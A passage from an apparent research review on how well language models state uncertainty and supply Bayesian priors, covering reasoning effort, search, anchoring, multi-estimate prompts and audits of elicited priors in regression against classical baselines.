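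All three OpenAI models became more accurate at higher effort settings, and the others did not. Missing answers are unlikely to explain the improvement, because the OpenAI models answered more questions at high effort than at low, and the additional questions were probably harder. A more likely reason is that "low" effort differs between companies. The researchers used each company's own settings where they existed, and GPT-5.2 may do much less reasoning at low effort than Claude Opus 4.5 does.

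Gemini 3 Pro left 21.5% of questions unanswered at low effort, which could account for its whole apparent decline in accuracy at high effort. A rough calculation assumes that effort doesn't affect Gemini's accuracy and that its errors follow a bell curve with a median size of 20.9%, its median at high effort. If none of the skipped questions would have been among its better answers, the median of the remaining errors is the 39th percentile of the full set. That is 15.9%, the same as Gemini's median at low effort.

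The same problem affects the one significant pooled result. Intervals became wider relative to the estimates as effort rose (p = 0.001), but coverage did not improve. The models may have become more cautious, or they may have answered more hard questions, which would get wide intervals at any effort level.

Renda and colleagues varied o4-mini's reasoning effort on their own benchmark, and GPT-4o's temperature, which controls how random its word choice is. Neither change made much difference.

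On forecasts, by contrast, at least one model gained. Qin and Andriushchenko varied the effort of four models that received a short background text but could not search. These are the coverage figures for 90% intervals:

| Model | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
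| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | – | 65.0% |

With 1,000 questions, only the gain for Opus is clearly larger than chance would produce. Its log interval score also improved, from 7.45 to 6.74 (lower is better). Wider intervals alone can improve an overconfident model's score, so it is unclear whether Opus made better forecasts or just gave wider intervals.

This is consistent with the same model's flat errors on population statistics, because coverage can rise while the best guesses stay the same. The kind of question could matter too. A model forecasting the silver deficit can recall recent deficits, look for a trend and identify what might break it, but a model that has no information about a particular country's personality scores has little to reason about. Hobor and colleagues similarly argue that longer reasoning can't make up for missing knowledge.

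A larger reasoning budget may even do harm. *Think with moderation* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested reasoning models on questions about climate. According to Hobor and colleagues' summary, larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident, because accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed high. This finding concerns confidence in answers rather than the width of intervals, but it is a reason not to choose the highest reasoning setting automatically.

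### Search and background information

Hobor and colleagues also ran a small experiment with web search. They took 25 questions from each of their four datasets, let models run up to five searches per question at low effort, and compared the answers with those the same models gave without search.

Search made the answers significantly worse overall (p = 0.009), and the answer with search was better in only 39.8% of comparisons. The median absolute error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, and did not change significantly for Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5.2 it fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but this result comes from 32 comparisons and could be chance (p = 0.21).

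The paper's methods section lists six models, but its results cover only four, leaving out GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. Results for those two would have helped test the researchers' conclusion that search disrupts models with good knowledge and modestly helps weaker ones. GPT-5.2 is their only example of a model that search helped. Sonnet doesn't fit the conclusion, because search hurt it even though its median percentage error at low effort in the main test was higher than GPT-5.2's. A safer conclusion is that search made two of the four models worse on these questions.

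One likely reason is that the web rarely contains the exact statistic. Suppose, using invented figures, that 22% of a subgroup have hypertension and that a model would guess 25% without searching. It then searches and finds a health agency's page that gives 48% for all adults. The page is correct, but it describes the wrong population. If the model moves halfway towards 48%, it answers 36.5%, which is much worse than its original guess.

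The results by dataset partly fit this explanation. Search did worst on the NHANES health survey, where it improved only 25% of the answers, and the benchmark's NHANES subgroups are unlikely to have dedicated web pages. But search improved only 47% of the answers about the NCD collaboration's country statistics, which are online. Perhaps the search tools returned articles about noncommunicable diseases rather than the data files.

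Future quantities are different because news articles often give the latest value of the exact quantity in the question. Last month's gasoline price, for example, is a good starting point for next month's. Qin and Andriushchenko compared three versions of their forecasting test: the question alone, the question with a short background text, and the question with both the background text and search of the news archive. They report that the background text generally helped and that search helped further, most of all for open-weight models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. They think these models' main weakness is a lack of information.

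Stronger models showed no clear gain in coverage from search. GPT-5.1 covered 74.6% of the answers with search and 76.0% to 78.4% with the background text alone, depending on the effort setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 68.0% with search and 69.9% to 72.7% without. Both models had slightly lower coverage with search, though the differences may be due to chance.

The gain from the background text is a little surprising, since the three samples Qin and Andriushchenko print contain no numbers. The sample for the silver question only explains that a deficit arises when demand exceeds supply, and why that matters. If such texts improve the intervals, it is probably by making clear what the question is about.

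The forecasting prompt also included an instruction to mark each article as relevant or not and to use only the relevant ones. A similar instruction might have prevented some of the damage in Hobor and colleagues' experiment, if figures for the wrong population caused it.

### Answer format and instructions

Renda and colleagues asked o4-mini and GPT-4o to give the same distribution by its parameters, by five quantiles, and by its mean and standard deviation. They also varied the system prompt, a general instruction that comes before the question. They conclude that none of these settings had a consequential effect. Hobor and colleagues summarise the benchmark slightly differently, saying that different ways of eliciting the answer led to modest improvements.

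The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of format, because the three prompts also differ in their examples and warnings. The prompt that asks for parameters explains at length how to avoid mistakes with the lognormal distribution. Without that warning, this format might have produced much worse results.

Many users begin a prompt by telling the model that it is an expert. This comparison can't show whether that helps, because all three prompts start by calling the model "a statistical expert".

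An unfamiliar answer format can make a model's estimates much less accurate. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave four models, including Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma 4, probability problems with exact answers. The models had to reply on a scale from 0 to 100, 0 to 13 or 0 to 15. The two short scales raised the average error by 6.8 to 11.5 percentage points. Jhang preregistered this test, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. Few analysts would use a scale from 0 to 13, but the result suggests that it is better to ask for quantities in the units people normally use and convert them afterwards.

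### Leaving out the probability

Models often give a range without being asked for one. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 for the population of Montreal in 2027, it forecast about 4.76 million and added a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. Nobody can judge whether such a range is too narrow, because it comes without a probability that the true value falls inside it.

To see what the probability contributes, the researchers ran their forecasting test with and without a stated level of 90%:

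| Model | Coverage, no level | Coverage, 90% stated | Score, no level | Score, 90% stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 75.3% | 11.44 | 7.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.0% | 73.6% | 10.71 | 7.00 |

When the prompt doesn't specify a confidence level, 67% coverage is not by itself a sign of overconfidence. The model would be well calibrated if its "interval" meant a range with a two-in-three chance of containing the answer. But a user who assumes that an unlabelled range is nearly certain to contain the answer will be wrong about a third of the time.

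The scores (lower is better) improved more than the increase in coverage suggests. For GPT-5.4, stating the level added 71 hits in 1,000 questions. If these hits accounted for the whole improvement, the correct answer to each of those questions would previously have been outside the interval by a factor of about 18. Some of the largest remaining misses probably shrank too. Stating the level takes no extra work, and it changed GPT-5.4's coverage more than reasoning effort changed the coverage of any model in the forecasting test except Opus 4.5.

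### Numbers already in the prompt

People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, which psychologists call anchoring. Jhang tested for this in five models, one of them at two levels of effort, using 50 factual questions. Jhang asked each question both without a number and with one that was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. The models were told that the number came from either an unrelated random-number generator or a reliable reference source. In the random version, Jhang also asked whether the answer was higher or lower than the number.

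Jhang measures the effect with an index:

index = [ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

An index of 0 means the number had no influence, and an index of 1 means the estimate moved in full proportion to it. If the true value is 100, the two numbers are 150 and 67. A model with an index of 0.49 might then answer 122 after seeing 150 and 82 after seeing 67.

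The table gives the average index when the model gave a single estimate, and when it gave five weighted estimates, which Jhang averaged:

| Model | Random number, one estimate | Random, five | "Reliable" number, one estimate | "Reliable", five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
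| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | 0.34 | −0.37 | 0.60 |

Random numbers had almost no effect on the stronger models. The single-estimate figures for the last two models are too uncertain to interpret. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the 95% interval for the random number runs from −0.92 to 0.97.

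Only three of the anchoring tests were confirmatory, meaning they counted as preregistered hypothesis tests. Two tested whether a random number shifts the estimates of Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, and the third tested whether five estimates change the number's effect on Sonnet. None found a significant effect. All the results for the "reliable" number are descriptive. Jhang excluded GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini Flash from the confirmatory anchoring tests because they recalled 80% to 85% of the answers in a trial run.

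That is a serious limitation for anyone interested in unknown quantities. A random number shouldn't affect a model's answer when the model can recall the height of a mountain, but it might when the model has to estimate the average weight of an obscure subgroup. Sonnet stayed in the confirmatory tests although it could recall 70% of the trial answers, so recall may also explain most of its resistance to random numbers.

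The effect of the supposedly reliable number is more striking, given how many questions these models could answer correctly without it. If Sonnet had copied the number whenever it couldn't answer correctly on its own, and ignored it otherwise, its index would have been about 0.3. That estimate is rough because the 70% comes from a trial run of only ten questions. Sonnet's actual index was 0.49, which suggests that it sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The number had almost no effect on Gemini Flash at high effort.

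Moving towards a reliable source is sensible, but an analyst may paste in an outdated figure, or a search may return one for the wrong population. GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 would then move nearly halfway towards it. A shift like this would explain why web search made Sonnet 4.5 worse, although Jhang tested a later version and did not use search.

### Asking for five estimates

People can sometimes improve their accuracy by guessing twice and averaging the two. Jhang's five-estimate format is meant to get a similar benefit from one reply. The model writes five estimates with weights that add up to 1, and the weighted average becomes the final answer. For one question about a fictional birdwatcher, GPT-6.1 Sol gave probabilities of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925%, close to the 2% the model gave when asked for a single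 answer in a separate query.

The five estimates are not independent, because the model has already written the first when it writes the second. If the first is badly wrong, the others probably will be too.

In the anchoring experiment, the format had no consistent effect on the influence of random numbers. It increased the influence of the "reliable" number in all six rows of the table, but the increase was clearly above zero in only three. This may be because a model with five places to fill puts the source's number in one of them. These comparisons are descriptive and are not corrected for the number of tests.

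Jhang's other preregistered experiments used probabilities instead of quantities. Across all the experiments, 11 of 45 confirmatory tests found an effect that held up, but only one was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set for practical importance. In that test, the prompt told gpt-oss-120b that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the answer should have been close to 100%. With a single estimate, the model was 7 points short on average, and with five it was 18 points short. The five-estimate format helped Sonnet 5.5 on the same task, reducing its shortfall from 25 points to 21.

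A second preregistered experiment separated the request for several estimates from the request for weights. It used the same four models as the test of response scales and problems with calculable answers, on which the average errors were:

| What the prompt asked for | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 5.1 |
| An answer after step-by-step arithmetic | 0.8 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.8 |
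| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 |

When Jhang ignored the weights and gave every estimate in the last row equal weight, the error changed by only 0.05 points, so asking for the weights must have led the models to write worse estimates. On problems like these, the model should do the arithmetic once and carefully. This result may not apply to quantities that no one can calculate, where different guesses could contain different information.

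On the factual questions without an anchor, the spread of the five estimates was a good guide to their error. This is the most useful result for elicitation, but it is exploratory, because Jhang thought of the analysis after seeing the data. The rank correlation between spread and error was 0.90 for Sonnet 5.5, 0.84 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.57 for Qwen3-8B. GPT-6.1 Sol was off by about 3% on average on the half of the questions with the smaller spread, and by a factor of about 1.5 on the other half.

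Some of this link arises because the questions mix facts the model has memorized with quantities it must estimate. When it has memorized the answer, its five numbers are nearly identical and correct. The spread would probably be less informative on a benchmark of derived statistics, where the model has to estimate every answer. The spread was also too small to use as a standard deviation. Across all versions of the questions, it was below about 16% in three quarters of GPT-6.1 Sol's replies, far less than the typical error in the less certain half. An analyst could still use it to decide which answers to check.

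### Inferring a prior without asking for it

All these experiments ask the model to describe its own uncertainty. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried to recover it from a series of ordinary predictions instead. They adapted a method that psychologists use on people and applied it to GPT-4. For the length of men's lives, it works like this:

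1. Tell the model a man's current age and ask how old he will be when he dies.
2. Pick a new age at random between 1 and the predicted age at death.
3. Start again with the new age, without showing the model any earlier answers.
4. Run many such chains and collect the last prediction from each.

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps. In theory, the final predictions are random draws from the model's prior. The condition is that the model answers by drawing at random from its posterior:

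p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Suppose a model's prior gives men a 25% chance of dying at 60 and a 75% chance of dying at 80. If a man is already over 60, the model must predict 80. If he is younger, Bayes' rule puts the probability of death at 60 at 30.8%, because any given age below 60 makes up a larger share of a 60-year life than of an 80-year one. Each step of a chain draws a random current age below the last prediction, and the model samples a new prediction from that age. If every chain starts with a prediction of 60, the share predicting 60 falls to 30.8% after one step, 25.4% after two and 25.0% after three, where it stays because it has reached the prior.

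This prior describes how long individual men live. A prior for their average lifespan would be much narrower, and an analyst who wants one has to design different predictions and a different rule for generating the next piece of data.

The priors recovered from GPT-4 resembled those psychologists had found in people, both for everyday quantities such as film takings and for cause and effect. Zhu and Griffiths compared several of them by eye because only plots of the human data were available. They also tested whether the recovered priors explained a separate set of GPT-4's judgements about causes. For causes that produce an effect, the recovered prior did barely better than a flat one (a correlation of 0.86 against 0.85). For causes that prevent an effect, it did better by more (0.79 against 0.72), though the average error was slightly higher. They then applied the method to events with no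 precedent, such as the arrival of superhuman AI.

The coin-flip results are harder to believe because, taken literally, they imply that GPT-4 has a prior in which most coins are extremely biased. At each step of a chain, GPT-4 received the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in the next hundred. A simulated coin with that share of heads then produced the ten flips for the next step. After 12 steps, most chains were close to all heads or all tails.

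*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers a simpler explanation. A model might repeat the share it has seen, predicting 70 heads in a hundred after seeing 7 in ten. The share of heads in the simulated flips would then drift at random until the flips were all heads or all tails, after which it could not change. The chains would end at these extremes whatever the model's prior about coins. This process would be detectable because the share of chains ending at all heads would equal the share of heads at the start. If every chain started with 3 heads in ten, 30% would end at all heads.

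Cui and Yu therefore propose running the chains from different starting values. A real prior should be the same whatever the starting value. GPT-4o-mini failed this test on coins, and its results matched the formula for a model that repeats what it sees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, with a prior centred on a fair coin. All six models passed on life expectancy. Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4, but Zhu and Griffiths started their coin chains from three values. Splitting their results by starting value would show whether the same problem affects them.

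Chains can pass the test even when the recovered spread is wrong. The theory applies only if the model's answers are random draws from the posterior, and a model may give its single most likely answer instead. In the example above, such a model would predict 80 whenever the man is alive, whatever his age. Its chains would settle on 80 from every starting value and pass the test, but the result would omit the 25% chance of dying at 60.

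## Elicited priors put to work in statistical models

A regression model predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features, and the weights, called coefficients, are unknown quantities. An analyst with records of only 20 house sales can't estimate eight coefficients well from the data alone. But the analyst can describe the problem to a language model, ask for a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient, and combine these priors with the sales data.

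Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, use a typical prompt for eliciting priors. They tell the model that it is an expert statistician who can't see the data, describe the dataset and each feature, and ask for one sentence of reasoning per feature followed by the numbers. The features and the outcome are measured in standard deviations from their averages. A reply of (0.4, 0.1) for floor area means that the model predicts a house one standard deviation larger than average will sell for 0.4 standard deviations more, and assigns about a 95% probability to the figure being between 0.2 and 0.6.

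The analyst could also paste the 20 sales into a prompt and ask the language model to price the next house, but that takes a new query for every house and produces no coefficients to inspect. With an elicited prior, the analyst queries the language model once, then uses ordinary Bayesian arithmetic to estimate the coefficients and price each house.

### One coefficient and three priors

Suppose the true coefficient is 0.5 and the noise in the outcome has a standard deviation of σ = 1. An estimate from n observations alone then has a typical error of 1/√n, or 0.22 with 20 observations. As in the earlier example of average weight, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate from the data. A prior with standard deviation τ counts for as much as σ²/τ² observations, so a stated standard deviation of 0.1 is worth 100 observations, and one of 0.5 is worth four. These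 are the typical errors with three different priors:

| Observations | Data alone | Mean 0.4, SD 0.1 | Mean −0.2, SD 0.1 | Mean −0.2, SD 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.040 | 0.022 |

With 20 observations, the good prior cuts the error by more than half. Without it, the analyst would need 120 observations to do as well. The bad prior with the narrow spread carries five times the weight of the 20 observations and gives the coefficient the wrong sign, with a posterior mean of about −0.08. The estimate rises to 0.27 at 200 observations and 0.47 at 2,000, so the harm fades slowly. A prior with the same bad centre but a wide spread does no harm.

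The earlier condition for when a prior improves on the data alone also applies here. Zou and Liu show that a prior meets it at every sample size if its stated standard deviation is at least 71% of its actual error. Otherwise, the prior helps only up to a certain number of observations, which is two for the narrow bad prior.

### Evidence in favour

Selby and colleagues showed that language models can return usable priors from a single prompt. In a test by Renda and colleagues, a model's prior improved about 70% of the estimates made from five observations. AutoElicit, an algorithm from 2025, extends the idea to the coefficients of linear models. It words the same request to a language model in many ways and combines the replies, equally weighted, into a single prior called a mixture. If three quarters of the replies put a coefficient near 0.4 and the rest put it near 0, the mixture has a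 large peak near 0.4 and a small one near 0.

Its developers tested it on public datasets and on a private one containing sensor recordings from people living with dementia, where the task was to detect urinary tract infections. A model is unlikely to have seen private data in training, and the developers checked whether it had memorised rows of the public datasets. They report that the method gave lower prediction errors than uninformative priors and saved more than six months of labelling on the infection task.

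Clinical trials are another natural use for elicited priors, since each observation requires a patient. *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) used priors from Llama 3.3 and MedGemma, Google's medical model, to analyse safety data from trials at several centres. It compared them with a prior based on a meta-analysis of earlier trials, which is a harder standard than an uninformative prior. The paper concludes that LLM priors could substantially reduce the number of patients a trial needs. But a smaller trial also has fewer observations to correct a wrong prior.

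### Two sets of priors from the same model

A model can also offer a choice of priors. Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, asked models for a "moderately informative" set and a wider "weakly informative" set, along with their confidence in each. They tested Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small OpenAI model, which the paper calls both o4-mini and 4o-mini, on two datasets, one on heart disease and one on the strength of concrete.

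The models got the direction of every effect right. They predicted, for example, that men have a higher risk of heart disease and that more water makes concrete weaker. The widths were less good. To score them, Riegler and colleagues compared each prior with the estimate from the full dataset, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and rises steeply when a prior gives little probability to the values that the data support. A prior with the right centre that is ten times too wide scores 1.8. One with the right width whose centre is three standard deviations off scores 4.5. These are the averages, where lower is better:

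| Model | Heart disease, moderate | Heart disease, weak | Concrete, moderate | Concrete, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 2.15 | 1.07 | 1.67 | 2.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.04 | 1.55 | 1.09 | 2.37 |
| OpenAI model | 2.38 | 4.19 | 22.50 | 3.73 |

In three of the six comparisons, the more informative set fitted worse. On heart disease, all three models had put 60% or 65% of their confidence in that set. Riegler and colleagues call this a second layer of overconfidence, in which the models misjudge which of their own priors is better. Three results out of six are weak evidence for this, because even well-calibrated confidence of 60% to 65% would be wrong 35% to 40% of the time. The figure of 22.50 is stronger evidence, though of ordinary overconfidence. It comes mostly from the OpenAI model's priors for three concrete ingredients and the curing time, which were very narrow and in the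 wrong place.

The wide sets had the opposite fault. For heart disease, Gemini and the OpenAI model centred theirs on zero, which treats blood pressure as equally likely to raise or lower the risk, although each model's other set included a direction. Only Claude's wide set kept a direction.

None of the priors improved predictions significantly on either dataset. Both datasets were large enough for the data to outweigh the prior, so this is weak evidence about whether the priors would help with small samples.

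### An audit with stronger baselines

In November 2026, Zou and Liu published the most thorough test of the practice. They had three complaints about the earlier evidence. Some benchmarks use artificial coefficients close to what an expert would guess, so a sensible prior can't fail. The public datasets appear in hundreds of tutorials, often with the signs of the coefficients, so a model may reproduce the answer from its training data. No earlier study had compared elicited priors with the best priors that need no language model.

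The last point turned out to matter most. A simple "weak" prior centres every coefficient on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Empirical Bayes also centres on zero but chooses the spread from the data, so it pulls the coefficients strongly towards zero when the data suggest that most are small. Zou and Liu compared each elicited prior with whichever classical method did best on that dataset. They drew 100 random training samples for each sample size, and these are the average prediction errors with 20 observations:

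| Dataset | Weak prior | Best classical prior | Elicited prior | Change against best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York house sales, 2026 | 1.125 | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| California housing, artificial outcomes | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes progression | 0.972 | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| California housing, real outcomes | 2.193 | 1.726 | 2.162 | +25% |

The elicited priors came from Claude Opus 4.7, except those for New York, which came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. Zou and Liu report a clear gain on New York, marginal gains on the next two and a loss on the last.

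In the diabetes row, the elicited prior's advantage depends heavily on what it is compared with. It beat the weak prior by 13%, but nearly all of that gain came from pulling the coefficients towards modest values, which empirical Bayes also did without using a language model.

The New York gain is also less useful in practice than it looks, because with 20 sales and eight features, even the elicited prior, the best in the comparison, did no better than predicting the average price for every house. That would give an error of about 1, since the outcome is in standard deviations. The elicited prior was more useful for estimating the coefficients, where its error was 25% lower than that of empirical Bayes. Its advantage in prediction fell to 2.2% with 50 sales and was gone by 100.

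On the real California data, the result depends on a few extreme districts. When Zou and Liu dropped test points far outside the range of the training data, Claude's prior had the lowest error of the six they compared, at 0.686 against 0.705 for the weak prior. Including those points reverses the conclusion, so the choice of prior depends on whether an analyst cares about typical districts or the average error over all of them.

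### Where the information comes from

To check what the model contributes, Zou and Liu repeated each request with the features renamed "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on. Claude then gave every coefficient a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the same as the weak prior. Gemini also gave means at or near zero. The gains must therefore come from the names and descriptions, though this test can't distinguish understanding from memory.

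The models in the study could not have memorized the sales in the New York dataset, because all 1,434 took place between 20 May and 30 June 2026, after the models' cutoff dates. They could still have learned that larger houses cost more, but an analyst would want them to use such knowledge.

In another test on these data, the researchers gave the columns neutral names and attached the descriptions to the wrong columns. The priors followed the descriptions in all 20 shuffles, and a prior elicited this way made predictions 10% worse than the weak prior did. On most other datasets, where the columns kept their real names, shuffling the descriptions hardly changed the answers. A mislabelled column is therefore a danger, because the model is given no data that could reveal the mistake.

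Three artificial problems, about pressure loss in a pipe, particles settling in a fluid and a firm's costs, tested whether Gemini could work out coefficients that had not been published. The prompt described each setting without giving the formula. Gemini got the sign of every relevant coefficient right and gave every irrelevant feature a mean of exactly zero, but its magnitudes were inaccurate. Its prior beat the best classical prior by 5% to 7% on two problems with 20 observations and tied on the third.

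### Eighteen datasets chosen by rule

To avoid choosing favourable datasets, Zou and Liu wrote a selection rule before looking at any candidates. The rule produced 18 further problems, on subjects from bike sharing to air quality, which they tested only with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With 20 observations, the model's priors clearly beat the best classical method on six problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%. They made little difference on eight and raised the error by 8.8% to 57% on the other four.

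Two of the four are artificial datasets whose descriptions don't explain how the numbers were generated. One of these, supposedly about pollen, accounts for the 57%. Analysts who know their own data could avoid that mistake. The problems with the other two are harder to anticipate. In the air quality data, two features almost determine the outcome, so the true coefficients are far larger than the modest ones elicited from the model.

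The comparison is demanding, because an analyst doesn't know in advance which classical method will do best. The same elicited priors had lower errors than the plain weak prior on 14 of the 18 problems, but they beat a well-chosen automatic prior only about a third of the time. This difference between baselines probably explains much of the disagreement with papers that report more favorable results.

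Zou and Liu also tried a rule for deciding when to trust the language model. It accepts the elicited means if their distance from the weak-prior estimate is no greater than that estimate's distance from zero. In every sample, the rule correctly rejected the pollen prior but accepted the air quality prior. When the coefficients are large, the permitted distance is also large, so the rule can accept a poor guess.

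### The stated standard deviations

On the datasets for which Zou and Liu report it, the coverage of the models' 95% intervals for the coefficients ranged from 10% to 100%:

| Model | California (8 coefficients) | Diabetes (10) | Breast cancer (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88% | 100% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 90% | 20% |

Each figure is based on very few coefficients, and 10% means one out of ten. Across all three datasets, the figures are 75% for Claude, 50% for Flash-Lite and 61% for Gemini 3 Flash. These are better than the 9% to 44% that Hobor and colleagues found for population statistics, but an analyst could not know beforehand whether a new problem would resemble the diabetes dataset or the breast cancer one. The difference also affected predictions. On the breast cancer dataset with 20 patients, Claude's prior improved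 the log-loss, a measure of how accurate the predicted probabilities are, by 11.5%, while Flash-Lite's made it 16% worse.

*What LLMs Know but Don't Say* (Rezaeimanesh and Ghassemi, 2026) builds the prior for each coefficient from the model's next-token probabilities instead of from numbers the model states. The audit did not include this method, but on order-of-magnitude questions a similar one gave much better coverage at high confidence levels than written intervals did.

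### Why twenty replies are worth about one

AutoElicit and similar methods query a language model many times. This works if the errors differ between replies, so that they cancel in the average. Zou and Liu tested this by subtracting the true coefficients from each reply and correlating the errors across replies. The correlations averaged 0.92 to 0.99, whether the researchers repeated the same prompt, reworded it or, on most datasets, switched to another company's model.

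If single replies have a typical error E and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of K replies has a typical error of

E × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

Averaging 20 replies would reduce the error by 78% if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.95 between the errors, it reduces the error by 2.4%, and averaging an infinite number of replies would reduce it by 2.5%. The measurements for Flash-Lite are consistent with this small effect. With 20 replies, the distance between the average reply and the true coefficients went from 1.15 to 1.16 on the California dataset and stayed at 0.72 on the diabetes dataset.

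Rewording the prompt did no better overall. To imitate AutoElicit, the researchers had Gemini write 20 versions of the prompt and collected three replies to each. The averaged means were slightly closer to the truth than those from the original prompt alone on diabetes, but further from it on California and New York.

The high correlations between the models' errors could arise even if the models had not learned the same false information. Two models that answered zero to every question would have identical errors, and so a correlation of 1. Models that give cautious, rounded numbers come close to this when the true coefficients are large. Either way, a second reply gives the analyst almost no new evidence, even if it comes from a different company's model.

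The damage depends on how the analyst combines the replies. Suppose 20 replies all give a mean of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the truth is 0.1. A mixture of these identical replies still has a standard deviation of 0.2, so its 90% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.73 and contains the truth. Multiplying the 20 distributions, which statisticians call logarithmic pooling, treats each reply as a separate piece of evidence. The standard deviation shrinks to 0.2/√20 = 0.045, and the 90% interval narrows to 0.33 to 0.47, which is still centered on 0.4 and no longer contains the truth.

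*LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025) proposes logarithmic pooling to combine priors from several AI agents. Using real replies, Zou and Liu found that as the number of replies rose from one to 20, the coverage of pooled 90% intervals fell from 76% to 10% on the diabetes data and from 42% to 0% on the California data. The coverage of mixtures stayed about the same. AutoElicit uses a mixture and therefore avoids this loss of coverage, even if most of its rewordings are unnecessary.

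Multiplying the replies of both companies' models together produced a very confident prior, which gave the best average predictions of any prior on the real California data, with an error of 1.09 against 1.73 for the best classical prior. It kept the coefficients small, which presumably prevented wild predictions for the extreme districts. But it was among the worst priors on more typical districts, and its 90% intervals contained only 40% of the coefficients.

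### Effects alone and effects with the rest held fixed

Much of the shared error arises because the models tend to give how the outcome varies with one feature without holding the others fixed, while a regression coefficient describes what happens when that feature changes and the others stay the same.

Suppose house prices depend on floor area and number of rooms, which have a correlation of 0.8. The true coefficients are 0.6 for area and −0.1 for rooms, because dividing the same space into more rooms makes a house slightly less attractive. Houses with more rooms still cost more on average because they tend to be larger. A regression on rooms alone would give a coefficient of −0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.38, and one on area alone would give 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.52.

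If a model returns 0.52 and 0.38, both values are true of houses, but together they make a poor prior. They imply that a house one standard deviation above average on both features has a price 0.90 standard deviations above average. The correct figure is 0.50, and the prior overshoots it because it counts the value of the extra space twice.

The audit found this pattern on real features. On the diabetes data, Claude's prior means had a correlation of 0.97 with the effects of each feature alone, but only 0.44 with the regression coefficients. On the California data, the difference between the two kinds of effect accounted for 97% of Flash-Lite's squared error. The same confusion may explain why all three models greatly overestimated the effect of age in the heart disease data of Riegler and colleagues. Their regression also included the maximum heart rate a patient reached, which falls with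 age, so the heart rate coefficient captures part of the effect of age.

Zou and Liu explicitly told Flash-Lite to hold the other features fixed and gave it all the correlations between them, but its answers on the California dataset barely changed. They also tried using matrix algebra to convert Flash-Lite's and Claude's answers into estimates that hold the other features fixed, but this made predictions worse on every dataset.

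The two-feature example suggests why the algebra fails. The conversion recovers 0.6 and −0.1 exactly from 0.52 and 0.38. But models tend to give round numbers, and 98% of the means in the audit were multiples of 0.05. If the model rounds its answers to 0.5 and 0.4, the conversion gives 0.5 and 0. If it answers 0.5 for both, the conversion gives 0.28 for both. An error of 0.12 in one answer then becomes an error of 0.38 in a coefficient, and the magnification can be much worse with eight or ten correlated features.

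Newer models may make the mistake less often. On the California data, the means from Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.96 with the regression coefficients, compared with 0.78 for Flash-Lite. It is hard to tell whether this reflects better statistical reasoning or better recall, because the coefficients for this dataset are widely available online. The researchers did not run Gemini 3 Flash on the New York sales, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

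### Letting the data choose the spread

Since the models are better at directions than at uncertainty, Zou and Liu suggest keeping the model's means and discarding its standard deviations. The data then determine one common spread for all the coefficients. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated features, it works like this:

1. Estimate the coefficients from the data alone.
2. Calculate the average squared gap between these estimates and the model's means.
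3. Subtract σ²/n, the part of the gap that sampling noise would produce even if the model were exactly right.
4. Use the remainder as the prior's variance, or zero if the remainder is negative.

With 20 observations and σ = 1, noise accounts for 0.05 of the average squared gap between the model's means and the sample means. If the average squared gap is 0.25, the prior's variance is 0.20 and the data get 80% of the weight. If it is 0.06, the model's means were close to the sample means, so the prior's variance is 0.01 and the data get only 17% of the weight.

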